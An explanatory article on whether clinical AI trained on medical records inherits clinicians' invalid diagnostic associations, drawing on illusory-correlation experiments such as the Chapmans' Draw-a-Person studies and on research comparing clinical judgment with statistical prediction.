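# Whether clinical AI trained on medical records learns clinicians' false diagnostic associations

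## How a false belief about a sign becomes a pattern in medical records

Clinical AI is software that uses information held by a hospital or clinic to estimate things such as a patient's most likely diagnosis or risk of a complication. Developers build most of it with machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until its estimates fit the records of many past patients. Much of what those records contain depends on clinicians' choices about which complaints to write down, which tests to order and which diagnosis to enter. If many clinicians make the same mistake, it can create a pattern in the records that the program can learn.

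A believed link between a sign and a condition is an invalid association if independent evidence about patients does not support it. A "sign" here is any observation, symptom or test feature that someone takes as evidence for a diagnosis. The question is whether a model trained on medical records copies such associations or learns what happened to the patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) raised an early version of this concern in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* They pointed out that health data measure both patients' features and their outcomes imperfectly, so algorithms can reproduce existing errors of human judgment and even magnify them.

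### Records, labels and training

A US government guide, *Electronic Health Records*, lists the usual contents of a record: demographic and billing data, vital signs, laboratory results, radiology images, medications, medical histories, diagnoses and progress notes. Some of these are instrument measurements, such as a potassium level, but a diagnosis is somebody's conclusion. In clinical notes, clinicians record a patient's history, findings, suspicions and plan as free text, often mixing observation and opinion in one sentence. Even the presence of a potassium level in the record reflects some opinion, because someone had to think the test was worth ordering.

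To train a model, developers turn each past patient into an example with inputs and a label. The inputs are the facts the model may use, such as age, blood pressure and whether the sign is present. The label is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. For each example, the model produces a probability. A formula called the loss measures how far that probability is from the label, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Suppose that a share p of the patients with identical inputs have a positive label, and that the model gives all of them the probability q. Under the most common loss, the average for these patients is −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], which is smallest when q equals p. Because the loss compares predictions with the label and not with the disease itself, the model does best by predicting how often such patients received the label,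 even if the label is sometimes wrong.

A judgment label records what a clinician concluded, while an outcome label records what happened to the patient or what a definitive test showed. In their slide presentation *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan say that learning from human labels teaches an algorithm to automate human judgment, and they cite a 2016 system for detecting diabetic eye disease as an example. They trained their own heart attack model on whether an examination of the coronary arteries had found a blockage. They call this label a good but imperfect stand-in for the truth.

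It can be hard to tell which sort of label a dataset contains. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) gives the example of cardiovascular disease, which researchers could define by whether certain phrases occur in clinical notes. Such a label records what someone wrote about the patient's heart rather than its actual condition. In several large collections of chest X-rays, software assigned the labels by reading radiologists' reports, which adds another step between the patient and the label. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) notes that for one of these collections, CheXpert, the software's "no finding" label agreed with radiologists' annotations only to an F1 score of 0.76. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found.) The same label can contain both a radiologist's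 error and the software's misreading of the radiologist's report.

Random errors of this sort add noise to a model's estimates. Label bias is more serious because the recorded label differs systematically from what it stands for, in ways that depend on the patient's features. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) study the case in which clinicians test some groups less often than others and so diagnose them later. In their simulations, an uncorrected model underestimated risk in the underdiagnosed group, where 1.34 cases occurred for every one it predicted.

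Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be trained without a separate column of labels. In the first and largest stage of training, the program reads a stretch of text, predicts the next word or word fragment, and adjusts its numbers according to what actually follows. If notes that mention a sign often go on to name a certain disease, the model learns to give that disease a high probability after the sign, and the disease name works as a judgment label. In *Cognitive bias in clinical large language models*, Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues (2025) write more generally that a model may learn to associate certain descriptive words with certain clinical conclusions.

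Most language models learn mainly from general text, which contains few clinical notes, but hospitals have had a reason to train models on notes as well. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared 12 language models on three tasks involving clinical notes and found that smaller models trained on clinical text matched or beat much larger ones trained on general text. Notes can also serve as inputs while the labels come from elsewhere. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), the model receives what clinicians had documented up to a given moment and learns to predict events whose outcomes became known later. The researchers built both the questions and the answers from notes, so a label still depends on clinicians' opinions if the event itself does, as a suspected infection would but a death would not.

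### A worthless sign among 1,000 patients

In an invented example, a hospital sees 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a certain sign. A disease is present in 10% of patients with the sign and 10% of those without it, so the sign does not help predict the disease. The clinicians wrongly believe that the sign makes the disease more likely, and they diagnose it in 30% of patients with the sign and 5% of the rest. Within each group, whom they diagnose is unrelated to who has the disease.

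| | With the sign | Without the sign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Have the disease | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Have a charted diagnosis | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Have both | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Of the 100 patients the hospital diagnosed, 90 are healthy, and 90 of its 100 sick patients have no diagnosis. A check of the totals would not reveal these errors because the number of diagnoses matches the number of sick patients.

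Suppose a developer then trains a model to predict the charted diagnosis from the sign alone. The model predicts a probability of 0.30 for patients with the sign and 0.05 for those without it, a sixfold difference. If it were trained on whether patients actually had the disease, it would predict 0.10 for everyone, so as estimates of disease, the first figure is three times too high and the second is half what it should be.

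Developers commonly grade such a model by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains the AUC as the probability that a randomly drawn person with the condition scores higher than a randomly drawn person without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. When the charted diagnosis is the standard, there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one diagnosed and one undiagnosed patient. Only the diagnosed patient has the sign in 60 × 760 = 45,600 pairs, only the undiagnosed patient has it in 40 × 140 = 5,600, and the other 38,800 are ties. With each tie counted as half, the AUC is (45,600 + 38,800 / 2) / 90,000, or about 0.72. When the disease itself is the standard, only the sick patient has the sign in 20 × 720 = 14,400 pairs and only the healthy patient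 has it in 80 × 180 = 14,400, so the AUC is exactly 0.50.

A developer who has only the charted diagnoses sees the 0.72 and may consider it a modest success. Adding a million more patients would not change the figure, and neither would testing on new records from the same hospital or from another hospital whose clinicians hold the same belief.

The example is extreme because real clinicians also use signs that work. Their diagnoses therefore track disease to some degree, and a model trained on them would learn the valid associations along with the invalid one.

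### Illusory and spurious correlation

An illusory correlation is an error in what somebody believes about the data. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) takes its definition from the psychologist Loren Chapman, who in 1967 used the term for observers' reports of a correlation between two classes of events that are actually uncorrelated, correlated less strongly than reported, or correlated in the opposite direction.

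Watts and colleagues attribute the error partly to uneven attention. Whether a sign and a disease go together depends on four counts: patients with both, with the sign alone, with the disease alone, and with neither. People attend mostly to the patients with both, who are memorable and confirm what they expected. The invented hospital has 20 such patients, enough to give every clinician a striking case. Clinicians would also need the other three counts (180, 80 and 720) to see that the sign is worthless, but few people keep track of patients who had neither the sign nor the disease.

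A spurious correlation, by contrast, is present in the data but misleads anyone who reads it as a direct link. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites models that seemed to recognize pneumonia on chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens visible in the scans, which differed between hospitals. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that arise in the world from those created by how the sample was selected, and uses "shortcut" only for a model's reliance on either. A spurious correlation can still be useful. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so one may help to predict the other even though neither causes the other.

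In the invented hospital, the clinicians' belief is an illusory correlation, since the disease is equally common with and without the sign. Once they act on the belief, the sign becomes correlated with the charted diagnosis, which appears in the records of 30% of patients with the sign and 5% of those without it. This correlation reliably predicts what clinicians will write, and it is even causal, because the sign prompted the diagnosis. It misleads only when someone reads "diagnosis" as "disease". The metal tokens are a different problem, because the model uses the wrong cue even though the label may be correct, and scans from a hospital with different tokens will expose the fault. In the invented hospital, the model correctly predicts a label that is itself wrong.

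### The argument in four premises

The claim that clinical AI learns clinicians' false associations rests on four premises, and each of them is open to doubt.

**Clinicians share some invalid associations.** A model trained on many clinicians' records will largely average out errors that differ between them, such as one physician overrating a sign that another underrates, but not errors they share. In the best-known evidence, from the 1960s, Loren and Jean Chapman found that clinicians widely agreed about what certain signs in patients' drawings meant, though earlier research had failed to confirm those meanings. Physicians can also give a valid sign too much weight. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that physicians do this with salient signs of heart attack, such as chest pain. The main weakness of the evidence for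 shared errors is that findings about psychological tests from half a century ago may tell us little about the signs physicians rely on today.

Clinicians' false associations can enter the records as labels, when a clinician charts a diagnosis, and as inputs, when a suspicion leads to a test order or a remark in a note. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that much of the information in a record can lie in what staff did. It cites work on about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to published results for models with full records. It also describes an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUC was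 0.62 over all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning. An updated version's AUC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 under a similar restriction, so dependence on clinicians' actions has to be measured for each model. These figures show that clinicians' judgment in general, including correct judgment, enters the records. It is less certain that false associations do, because a clinician may revise a mistaken diagnosis when test results come back, leaving a final entry closer to the truth than the first suspicion.

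**Training preserves false associations.** A model lowers its training loss by matching the recorded diagnoses, whether or not they are correct. Yang and colleagues also note that neural networks, under some conditions, favor simple features over more predictive complex ones, and a single sign with a sixfold difference in diagnoses is a very simple feature. However, a model learns from many clinicians and many signs, and a language model also learns from textbooks and research, so the sound associations may outweigh the invalid one or correct it.

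Outcome labels can expose a false association, as they do in the example, where the AUC falls from 0.72 to 0.50. The main problem is that hospitals often know the outcome only for patients whom clinicians chose to test or treat, which is called selective labels. In the emergency visits that Obermeyer and Mullainathan studied, 98 to 99% of patients had no test result to compare with the model's prediction. Suppose the invented hospital gives the definitive test only to its 100 diagnosed patients, and finds the disease in 6 of the 60 with the sign and 4 of the 40 without. Both rates are 10%, which correctly suggests that the sign is worthless. But if the developer counts every untested patient as healthy, the rates become 6 in 200 and 4 in 800, and the sixfold difference in the diagnoses reappears in what looks like an outcome label. Leaving out the untested patients can also mislead. *Target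 Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related conditions from electrocardiograms, describes how clinicians' choice of whom to test can distort the results among the tested. A patient with a normal tracing may be tested only because something else alarmed the clinician, so a normal tracing can seem to raise the risk.

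## Illusory correlation among clinicians

The best-known evidence that clinicians share invalid associations comes from research on projective tests. These tests give the test-taker something vague to respond to, on the theory that the response will reveal their character and conflicts. In the Draw-a-Person test, which the psychologist Karen Machover published in 1949, a clinician asks the test-taker to draw a person on a blank sheet of paper. In the Rorschach test, the test-taker says what each of ten inkblots looks like. Chapman and Chapman (1982), in *Test results are what you think they are*, cite a survey in which these were the two most widely used psychological tests. Clinicians used such tests to help make decisions as serious as whether to commit or discharge a patient.

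Users of the Draw-A-Person test treated single features of a drawing as signs. A large head, for example, might indicate concern about intelligence, and large eyes might indicate paranoia. Schaeffer (1964), in *Clinical psychologists' ability to use the Draw-A-Person test*, noted that studies of particular signs had typically produced negative results by the early 1960s. Some psychologists replied that skilled clinicians judge overall adjustment and do not depend on any one sign. Schaeffer therefore gave 39 judges 30 drawings by women and told them that ten of the women were normal, ten neurotic and ten psychotic. The judges were 17 clinical psychologists, 17 trainees and five other people, three of them secretaries. No judge did reliably better than guessing, which would classify about ten drawings correctly, and clinical experience made no detectable difference. A judge would have needed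 about 15 correct answers to beat chance convincingly, so the study could have missed a slight skill but was unlikely to have missed a large one.

### The Draw-a-Person experiments

Loren and Jean Chapman wanted to know why clinicians kept trusting these signs. In *Genesis of Popular but Erroneous Psychodiagnostic Observations* (1967), they first asked clinicians which features they had noticed in drawings by patients with each of six problems. The 44 who replied agreed closely. Watts and colleagues report that 91% linked atypical eyes to suspiciousness and 82% linked a large or emphasized head to intelligence.

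The Chapmans then showed 45 drawings to students who did not know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about problems of the man who had supposedly made it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The Chapmans had assigned the statements at random, so no feature of the drawings was correlated with any problem. They then asked the students which features they had seen in the drawings by men with each problem. The students named largely the same features as the clinicians, including atypical eyes for suspiciousness and broad shoulders for worries about manliness.

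Hurry and carelessness do not explain the result. In the first experiment, the students saw each drawing for 30 seconds. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, report that the effect was just as strong when students went through the drawings once a day for three days, and when they could look at each for as long as they wished. The students still reported the false links when the Chapmans offered a cash prize for accuracy. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1973 that the illusion persisted even when the true correlation was negative, meaning that the sign appeared less often with the problem it supposedly revealed than without it.

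We cannot tell from the survey alone where the clinicians got their beliefs. Watts and colleagues point out that the same links appeared in the test's manuals, so a clinician could have learned them there without misreading any patients. But the students had read no manual and still believed they had found the links in the drawings. So a clinician who learned a false sign in training could look through many patients' drawings and become more convinced of it. The origin of the belief matters little for the medical record, as long as many clinicians hold it and write it down.

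Later research found only slightly more support for using human figure drawings in diagnosis. *What's Wrong with This Picture?*, a 2001 review for general readers by Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, found no strong evidence linking any specific sign to a personality trait or diagnosis. The one positive result researchers had found repeatedly was that people who draw human figures poorly have, as a group, somewhat higher rates of psychological disorder. A few scoring systems that combine many features into a general impression also looked promising. In a study of 52 children, one such system helped distinguish those with mood or anxiety disorders from the others.

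Even these results may reflect drawing ability more than emotion. In *Emotional Indicators in Children's Human Figure Drawings*, Catte (1998) ran 11 studies comparing drawings by children with emotional or behavioral difficulties with those of other children. A standard list of "emotional indicators" failed to distinguish mildly disturbed children from the others. It did distinguish severely disturbed children from others of the same age or mental age, but not from children with the same score on a scale of drawing maturity. Catte also describes a simpler explanation for oversized heads, that a child who does not plan ahead can easily draw the head too big.

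Clinicians kept using these tests long after they were criticized. Lilienfeld (2000) wrote that the Rorschach was still among the most frequently used assessment tools in clinical practice. In *Drawing a Close to the Use of Human Figure Drawings*, Imuta, Scarf and colleagues (2013) wrote that judging children's intelligence from their drawings was pervasive among psychologists and therapists in many countries.

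### Valid signs that clinicians missed

In the drawing studies, there were few real associations for clinicians to find. The Chapmans' next study, *Illusory Correlation as an Obstacle to the Use of Valid Psychodiagnostic Signs* (1969), included some signs that did have support. It examined Rorschach responses and male homosexuality, which American psychiatry classified as a disorder until 1973. Earlier researchers had tested 20 proposed signs and found support for only two, neither of which had any obvious connection with homosexuality. One was seeing a monstrous or threatening figure in the fourth inkblot.

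The Chapmans asked 32 clinicians what they had observed in the responses of homosexual men. The clinicians most often named responses that mentioned the anus, genitals, feminine clothing or figures of uncertain sex, although research had not supported any of these as signs of homosexuality. Hardly any of them named either of the two valid signs. When students then read made-up responses that had no statistical relation to the statements attached to them, they reported the same invalid signs as the clinicians.

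In other versions of the experiment, the Chapmans arranged the materials so that the valid signs were correlated with homosexuality. Tversky and Kahneman report that the illusion kept the judges from detecting real correlations. A record based on such judgments would therefore contain a false association and omit a real one. A model trained on the clinicians' conclusions could learn the false association but would have little from which to learn the real one.

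### How people come to see an absent link

The Chapmans attributed the error to verbal association. They had asked a separate group of people how strongly each problem called various parts of the body to mind, and these people associated "suspiciousness" with "eyes" more than with any other part. The links that students reported seeing were mostly ones that people already made between the words. Loren Chapman had found the same error in an earlier experiment without patients. He showed people pairs of words, each pair equally often, and warned them that they would have to report the frequencies. They still thought that "lion" had appeared with "tiger" more often than with "eggs".

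Tversky and Kahneman explained illusory correlation through memory. Seeing two things together strengthens the association between them, so people take a strong association as evidence that the two have often occurred together. But similar meaning can also make an association strong, and people do not separate the two causes. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by playing 98 people a recording of related word pairs, such as "knife" and "fork", and unrelated ones, such as "head" and "fork". Some listeners tried to recall the second word of each pair when given the first, and succeeded more than twice as often for related pairs. The others judged how often they had heard each pair, and rated the related pairs as more frequent although both kinds had occurred equally often.

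King and Koehler measured the effect more precisely with handwriting, which graphologists claim reveals personality. They gave 78 students a book of 40 handwriting samples, each with an invented personality profile, and warned them that some or all of the features might predict nothing. Half of the students received a version with every personality score reversed. The two groups' average judgments still had a correlation of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement), although they should have been opposed or unrelated if the students were responding to the data. Another group of students had rated how similar the words for handwriting features and personality traits were in meaning, as with "ascending" and "optimistic". Those ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in the average judgments.

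In the Chapmans' experiments, a student who saw no pattern might have felt obliged to report one and fallen back on intuition. King and Koehler addressed this in a second experiment by building nearly perfect correlations into the book, so that 58 new students had something real to report. When a correlation contradicted intuition, the students usually got its direction right but judged it much weaker than an equally strong one that fitted intuition. Handwriting speed was an exception. In one version of the book, the fast writers were almost always cautious, yet the students reported that they were impulsive. Speed had the strongest association in meaning of all the features. It was also among the hardest to rate consistently, which made it easier for the students to see what they expected.

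One researcher found that stronger verbal associations went with weaker illusory correlations. Lang, Raulin and Chapman (1978) responded in *Illusory correlation and associative strength of words* with an experiment in which 155 students saw an illusory correlation between words and the colors associated with them.

People's habit of attending mostly to the patients who have both the sign and the condition can then protect a belief that began with a verbal association. Suppose a clinic keeps drawings by 200 patients, with these invented numbers:

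| | Suspicious | Not suspicious | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical eyes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Ordinary eyes | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| All | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Sixty percent of the patients are suspicious whether they draw unusual or ordinary eyes, so the sign does not help identify suspicious patients. A careful clinician who remembers the 20 failures as well as the 30 successes would still conclude, correctly, that the sign is right more often than it is wrong. The clinician would have to check the row for ordinary eyes to see that suspiciousness is just as common there, and nobody has a reason to study the drawings in which nothing stood out.

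This also limits what clinicians can learn from feedback. If the clinician diagnoses suspiciousness from atypical eyes and later learns the truth about every one of those patients, the diagnosis will prove correct 60% of the time. Feedback is usually worse in practice, because no laboratory test can show whether a patient is suspicious, and a colleague who gives a second opinion may have read the first one or learned the same sign. Even complete feedback may not correct a false association. In experiments by Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011), people guessed whether good and bad behaviors came from members of a large group or a small one. They came to associate the more common kind of behavior with the larger group whether or not they learned the right answer after each guess. Those experiments did not involve patients, but many clinics likewise see one common condition and many common signs.

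### Base-rate neglect, overweighting and noise

Other errors of judgment can also put false diagnoses into a record, and they leave different patterns there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, helps to separate them:

odds of the disease given the sign = odds before seeing the sign × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of patients with the disease who have the sign, divided by the share of patients without the disease who have it. In the table above, 30 of the 120 suspicious patients and 20 of the 80 others drew atypical eyes. Both shares are 25%, so the ratio is 1, and seeing the sign should not change a clinician's estimate of whether a patient is suspicious. In an illusory correlation, the clinician typically believes the ratio is much higher than 1 when it is about 1.

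Base-rate neglect is an error in the other term of the formula, the prior odds. Suppose a sign occurs in 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of patients without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If one patient in 100 has the disease, the sign raises the odds from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4%. A clinician who forgets how rare the disease is might put the probability at 80%, but would still be right that patients with the sign are at greater risk. Overweighting a valid sign, as physicians may do with chest pain when they suspect a heart attack, also exaggerates a real increase in risk. A clinician who treated the ratio of 4 as 12 would put the same patient's risk at about 11%. Of these errors, illusory correlation distorts a ranking of patients by risk the most, because it moves some of them up the list for no valid reason.

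Clinicians can share an error even when their judgments are noisy, meaning that they disagree with one another or with their own earlier judgments. King and Koehler cite a review in which graphologists' interpretations of the same handwriting had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for untrained people. Most of the variation in one graphologist's readings is therefore not shared with other graphologists. But averaging many readings makes them much more reliable. The standard formula for the reliability of an average is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. For 20 graphologists it gives 8.4 / 8.98, or about 0.94, so two separate panels of 20 would agree almost perfectly. Yet the same review found that graphologists' inferences correlated with personality at 0.12 at best when the content of the text offered no clues. A model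 that learns from thousands of clinicians does something similar to averaging, so moderate agreement on an invalid sign is enough for the model to learn it.

### Beyond projective tests

Illusory correlations have also been found with a fixed-answer questionnaire, which might be expected to leave less room for interpretation than inkblots or drawings. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Dowling and Graham with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire scored on scales with names such as Depression. Students studied scale names paired with descriptions of behavior, arranged so that no description appeared with one scale more often than another. Undergraduates nevertheless reported a link for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the test reported one for nine. Training evidently did not protect the graduate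 students, and it may have given them more associations to draw on.

In physical medicine, the usual example is the belief that arthritis pain depends on the weather. In a 1996 study, Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky followed 18 arthritis patients for more than a year and found no statistically significant association between each patient's pain and the weather conditions that patient blamed for it. They also showed 97 college students random, uncorrelated sequences of numbers, and the students tended to see correlations in them. They suggested that this tendency helps explain the belief about weather.

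Eighteen patients are too few to rule out a weak effect, and a larger study has since found one. In 2019, William Dixon and colleagues reported on 2,658 people in the United Kingdom with long-term pain who recorded their symptoms in a smartphone app. Pain was modestly more likely on days with higher humidity, lower air pressure and stronger wind. Believers may therefore be exaggerating a real correlation, which Chapman's definition of illusory correlation also covers. Most of the believers in these studies were patients. Their belief could enter a clinical note as a patient's report, but the studies do not show that physicians use it to make diagnoses.

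In a 2016 study, Kelly Hoffman and colleagues asked 222 white medical students and residents to rate statements about biological differences between Black and white people. Some statements were true and others were false, such as the claim that Black people have thicker skin. About half of the trainees rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. The trainees also read two invented cases, one with a Black patient and one with a white patient, and judged how much pain each patient felt and how to treat it. Those who endorsed more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations for the Black patient.

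This study comes closer to what the first premise needs, because the false beliefs went with different decisions about patients. But it is weaker evidence of a shared error than the headline figure suggests. Half of the trainees endorsed at least one false statement, but on average a trainee endorsed only about 12% of the false statements. Trainees without the false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain higher than the white patient's, so the two groups' opposite tendencies would partly cancel in a pooled record of pain scores. The differences in treatment would not cancel, because trainees without the beliefs treated both patients equally accurately and the others did not. The study did not examine how the trainees acquired the beliefs, and they could have learned them from other people without misjudging a correlation among their own patients.

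### Objections from practice

Much of the evidence comes from students who spent an hour or less on invented cases. Clinicians see real patients, often repeatedly, and have more reason to get the answer right. Some of the apparent illusion could also be sensible reliance on prior beliefs, since 45 drawings are not enough reason to abandon a well-founded expectation. This explanation is weaker for the drawing signs, because the prior beliefs were wrong and research had already failed to confirm them. King and Koehler also told their students to judge only from the cases in front of them, but the students could not.

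The more serious problem is that clinicians may not diagnose according to the beliefs they report. The Chapmans' surveys recorded beliefs about signs, but a clinician who believes that oddly drawn eyes suggest suspicion may give the drawing little weight after talking with the patient for an hour. Schaeffer's experiment did collect diagnoses, and every judge misclassified several drawings by normal people and several by psychotic patients. Schaeffer thought the judges might be reacting to the drawings' artistic quality, which would fit the later warning by Lilienfeld and colleagues that clinicians tend to attribute mental illness to normal people who draw poorly. But the judges saw only the drawings, and none of these studies examined whether false signs influenced what clinicians wrote in patients' charts.

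The Rorschach has also recovered some of its reputation. Even in 2001, Lilienfeld and colleagues accepted that it could help identify schizophrenia and other conditions marked by disordered thinking, such as bipolar disorder. After researchers pooled the evidence on many individual scores, prominent critics who had called for clinicians to stop using the test withdrew that demand for four scores concerned with cognitive ability and impairment (Burin, Pignolo and colleagues, 2019, *Relationships Between Personality Features and the Rubber Hand Illusion*). The scores for psychosis and disordered thinking had the strongest support.

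Given these results, signs deserve more doubt when only a metaphor links them to a diagnosis. Drawing large eyes, for example, is connected with suspiciousness only through a metaphor, whereas a person who gives confused or badly fitting descriptions of an inkblot is showing the examiner a small sample of disordered thinking. Many medical signs, such as a high potassium level, have better foundations than either, because a known bodily process produces them or because researchers have checked them against definitive tests.

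Clinicians are most likely to falsely associate a sign with a condition when the sign's meaning resembles the condition, as eyes resemble watchfulness, and when they have to interpret the sign before recording it. The risk grows when the condition has no independent test, because the only check is then another clinician's opinion. Psychiatric impressions and judgments about a patient's pain or truthfulness often meet all three criteria. The diagnosis of a broken bone does not, because an X-ray can usually confirm it or rule it out, although a physician who underestimates the patient's pain may never order one.

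## Clinical judgment compared with statistical prediction

Decades before the Chapmans' experiments, some researchers began asking whether a formula could replace clinicians in combining evidence. The formulas did at least as well as clinicians in nearly every study, and these results became a standard argument for trusting an algorithm over an expert. Whether that argument applies to an algorithm that learned from experts depends on what the formulas predicted and who decided which predictions were right.

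### Two ways of combining the same facts

The psychologist Paul Meehl defined the terms of the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished the kind of facts gathered about a patient from the method of combining them into a prediction, and he compared only the methods. In the clinical method, a person considers the evidence, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table of past results turns the facts into a prediction, so the same facts always give the same answer.

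Clinical judgment and statistical prediction can both use any kind of fact. Grove and Meehl (1996) point out in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that a psychologist can interpret questionnaire scores informally or enter them in an equation. A researcher can even enter a nurse's remark that a patient is "withdrawn" by coding it as 1 if it appears in the chart and 0 if it does not. A prediction made by formula is therefore still statistical when its inputs include clinicians' opinions.

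In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl added to the definition of the statistical method that it must not only work automatically but also rest on relations that researchers have established between the data and the condition or event of interest. A program that prints a psychologist's stock interpretations of a test is automatic but does not meet the second requirement.

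In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess made the earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of, using 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. For each parolee, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of earlier offenses, pointed toward success according to expert opinion. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

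### What the comparisons found

By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula. He counted one as favoring the clinicians, but a critic later showed that its statistics were inflated and that it should have been counted as a tie. In all the others, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better.

William Grove and colleagues later searched for every study in English since the 1920s that had predicted human behavior or a health matter using both clinical judgment and a formula, and found 136. They converted the results to a common scale and counted one method as better only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as a formula being right 60% of the time and a clinician 50%. Formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 64 were ties. The clinicians had more information than the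 formula in most of the studies and never had less. The full analysis, published in 2000, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

The eight exceptions did not come from any one field or type of clinician. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the clinicians having more information than the formula. Clinicians' training and experience made little difference to how well they did against the formula.

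In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 67 studies, spanning 56 years, that compared mental health practitioners' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The formulas were somewhat more accurate, by 13% in the most rigorous group of studies. The gap varied with the type of prediction, the information available to the practitioners and the formulas, and the kind of formula used.

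A formula can predict better than human judges and still predict badly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of parole in Pennsylvania in which interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects and risk of future crime. None of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with outcomes in the following year. A formula using the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which still leaves most of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

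Formulas have done less well in medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies in which physicians and a rule assessed the same patients and the diagnosis was checked against an objective standard. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the physicians missed a similar proportion of cases, although in 9 of those the rule classified more patients as not ill. The rule missed more cases than the physicians in 8 comparisons and fewer in only 2, both times by classifying more patients as ill.

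Nine of the studies concerned pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. In one of them, with 7,940 emergency patients, physicians using their own judgment identified 69% of the patients who had a clot (the sensitivity) and correctly ruled one out in 70% of those who did not (the specificity). The Wells score, a widely used points system, had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 72%. In another study, a more cautious rule had a sensitivity of 96% but a specificity of only 25%, compared with 71% and 69% for physicians. Sanders and colleagues concluded that such differences probably reflect different thresholds for classifying a patient as ill.

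*Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) found much the same for predictions of patient outcomes. Across 41 studies, the median AUC was 0.73 for models and 0.71 for clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favored the models, 35 favored the clinicians and 58 showed no significant difference. The models were better calibrated, meaning that their predicted risks were closer to how often the events occurred, but only four studies compared calibration. Both reviews rated most of their studies as open to serious bias.

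The physicians in these studies had often examined the patients, while the rules used a few recorded facts. Dawes and colleagues explain earlier medical exceptions the same way. In one, a specialist who had taken the patient's history and done a physical examination predicted intensive care outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system, but a later version of the system outperformed such judgments. The Wells score includes the physician's own judgment, adding three points if the physician thinks a clot is at least as likely as any other explanation. Those points alone are enough to move a patient out of the lowest-risk group.

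For some conditions, then, a model that copied physicians would be copying judgments about as accurate as those of a validated rule. The physicians could still hold false beliefs, because useful information from the bedside could make up for them.

### Why formulas did well

Clinicians are inconsistent, and random variation in their ratings weakens the correlation between the ratings and the outcome. If a clinician rates the same patients twice and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.64, the correlation with the outcome is multiplied by the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. Ratings that would have correlated with the outcome at 0.50 without this variation then correlate at only 0.40. A formula avoids this loss because it always gives the same rating for the same data. This is why even a formula fitted to a clinician's own ratings can outperform the clinician, as Lewis Goldberg found in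 1970.

Some of the difference between clinicians' judgments and a weighted sum of the facts is systematic. Clinicians may respond to unusual combinations of facts or to an overall impression. Dawes and colleagues report that, in studies that separated the part of a judgment that a weighted sum could reproduce from the rest, only the reproducible part was related to the outcome.

The formula's weights can also be better. When researchers fit a formula to outcomes, each fact receives the weight that best predicts what happened to past patients, whatever anyone believed about it. The exact weights often matter little, and formulas that weight every fact equally do surprisingly well if each fact counts in the right direction. But Grove and Meehl, discussing a 30-item scale whose author had set the weights by judgment, write that the imperfect weights hardly mattered unless some items should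 not have been in the scale at all. An invalid sign is such an item. Equal weighting would keep the error, whereas fitting the formula to outcomes would bring the sign's weight close to zero.

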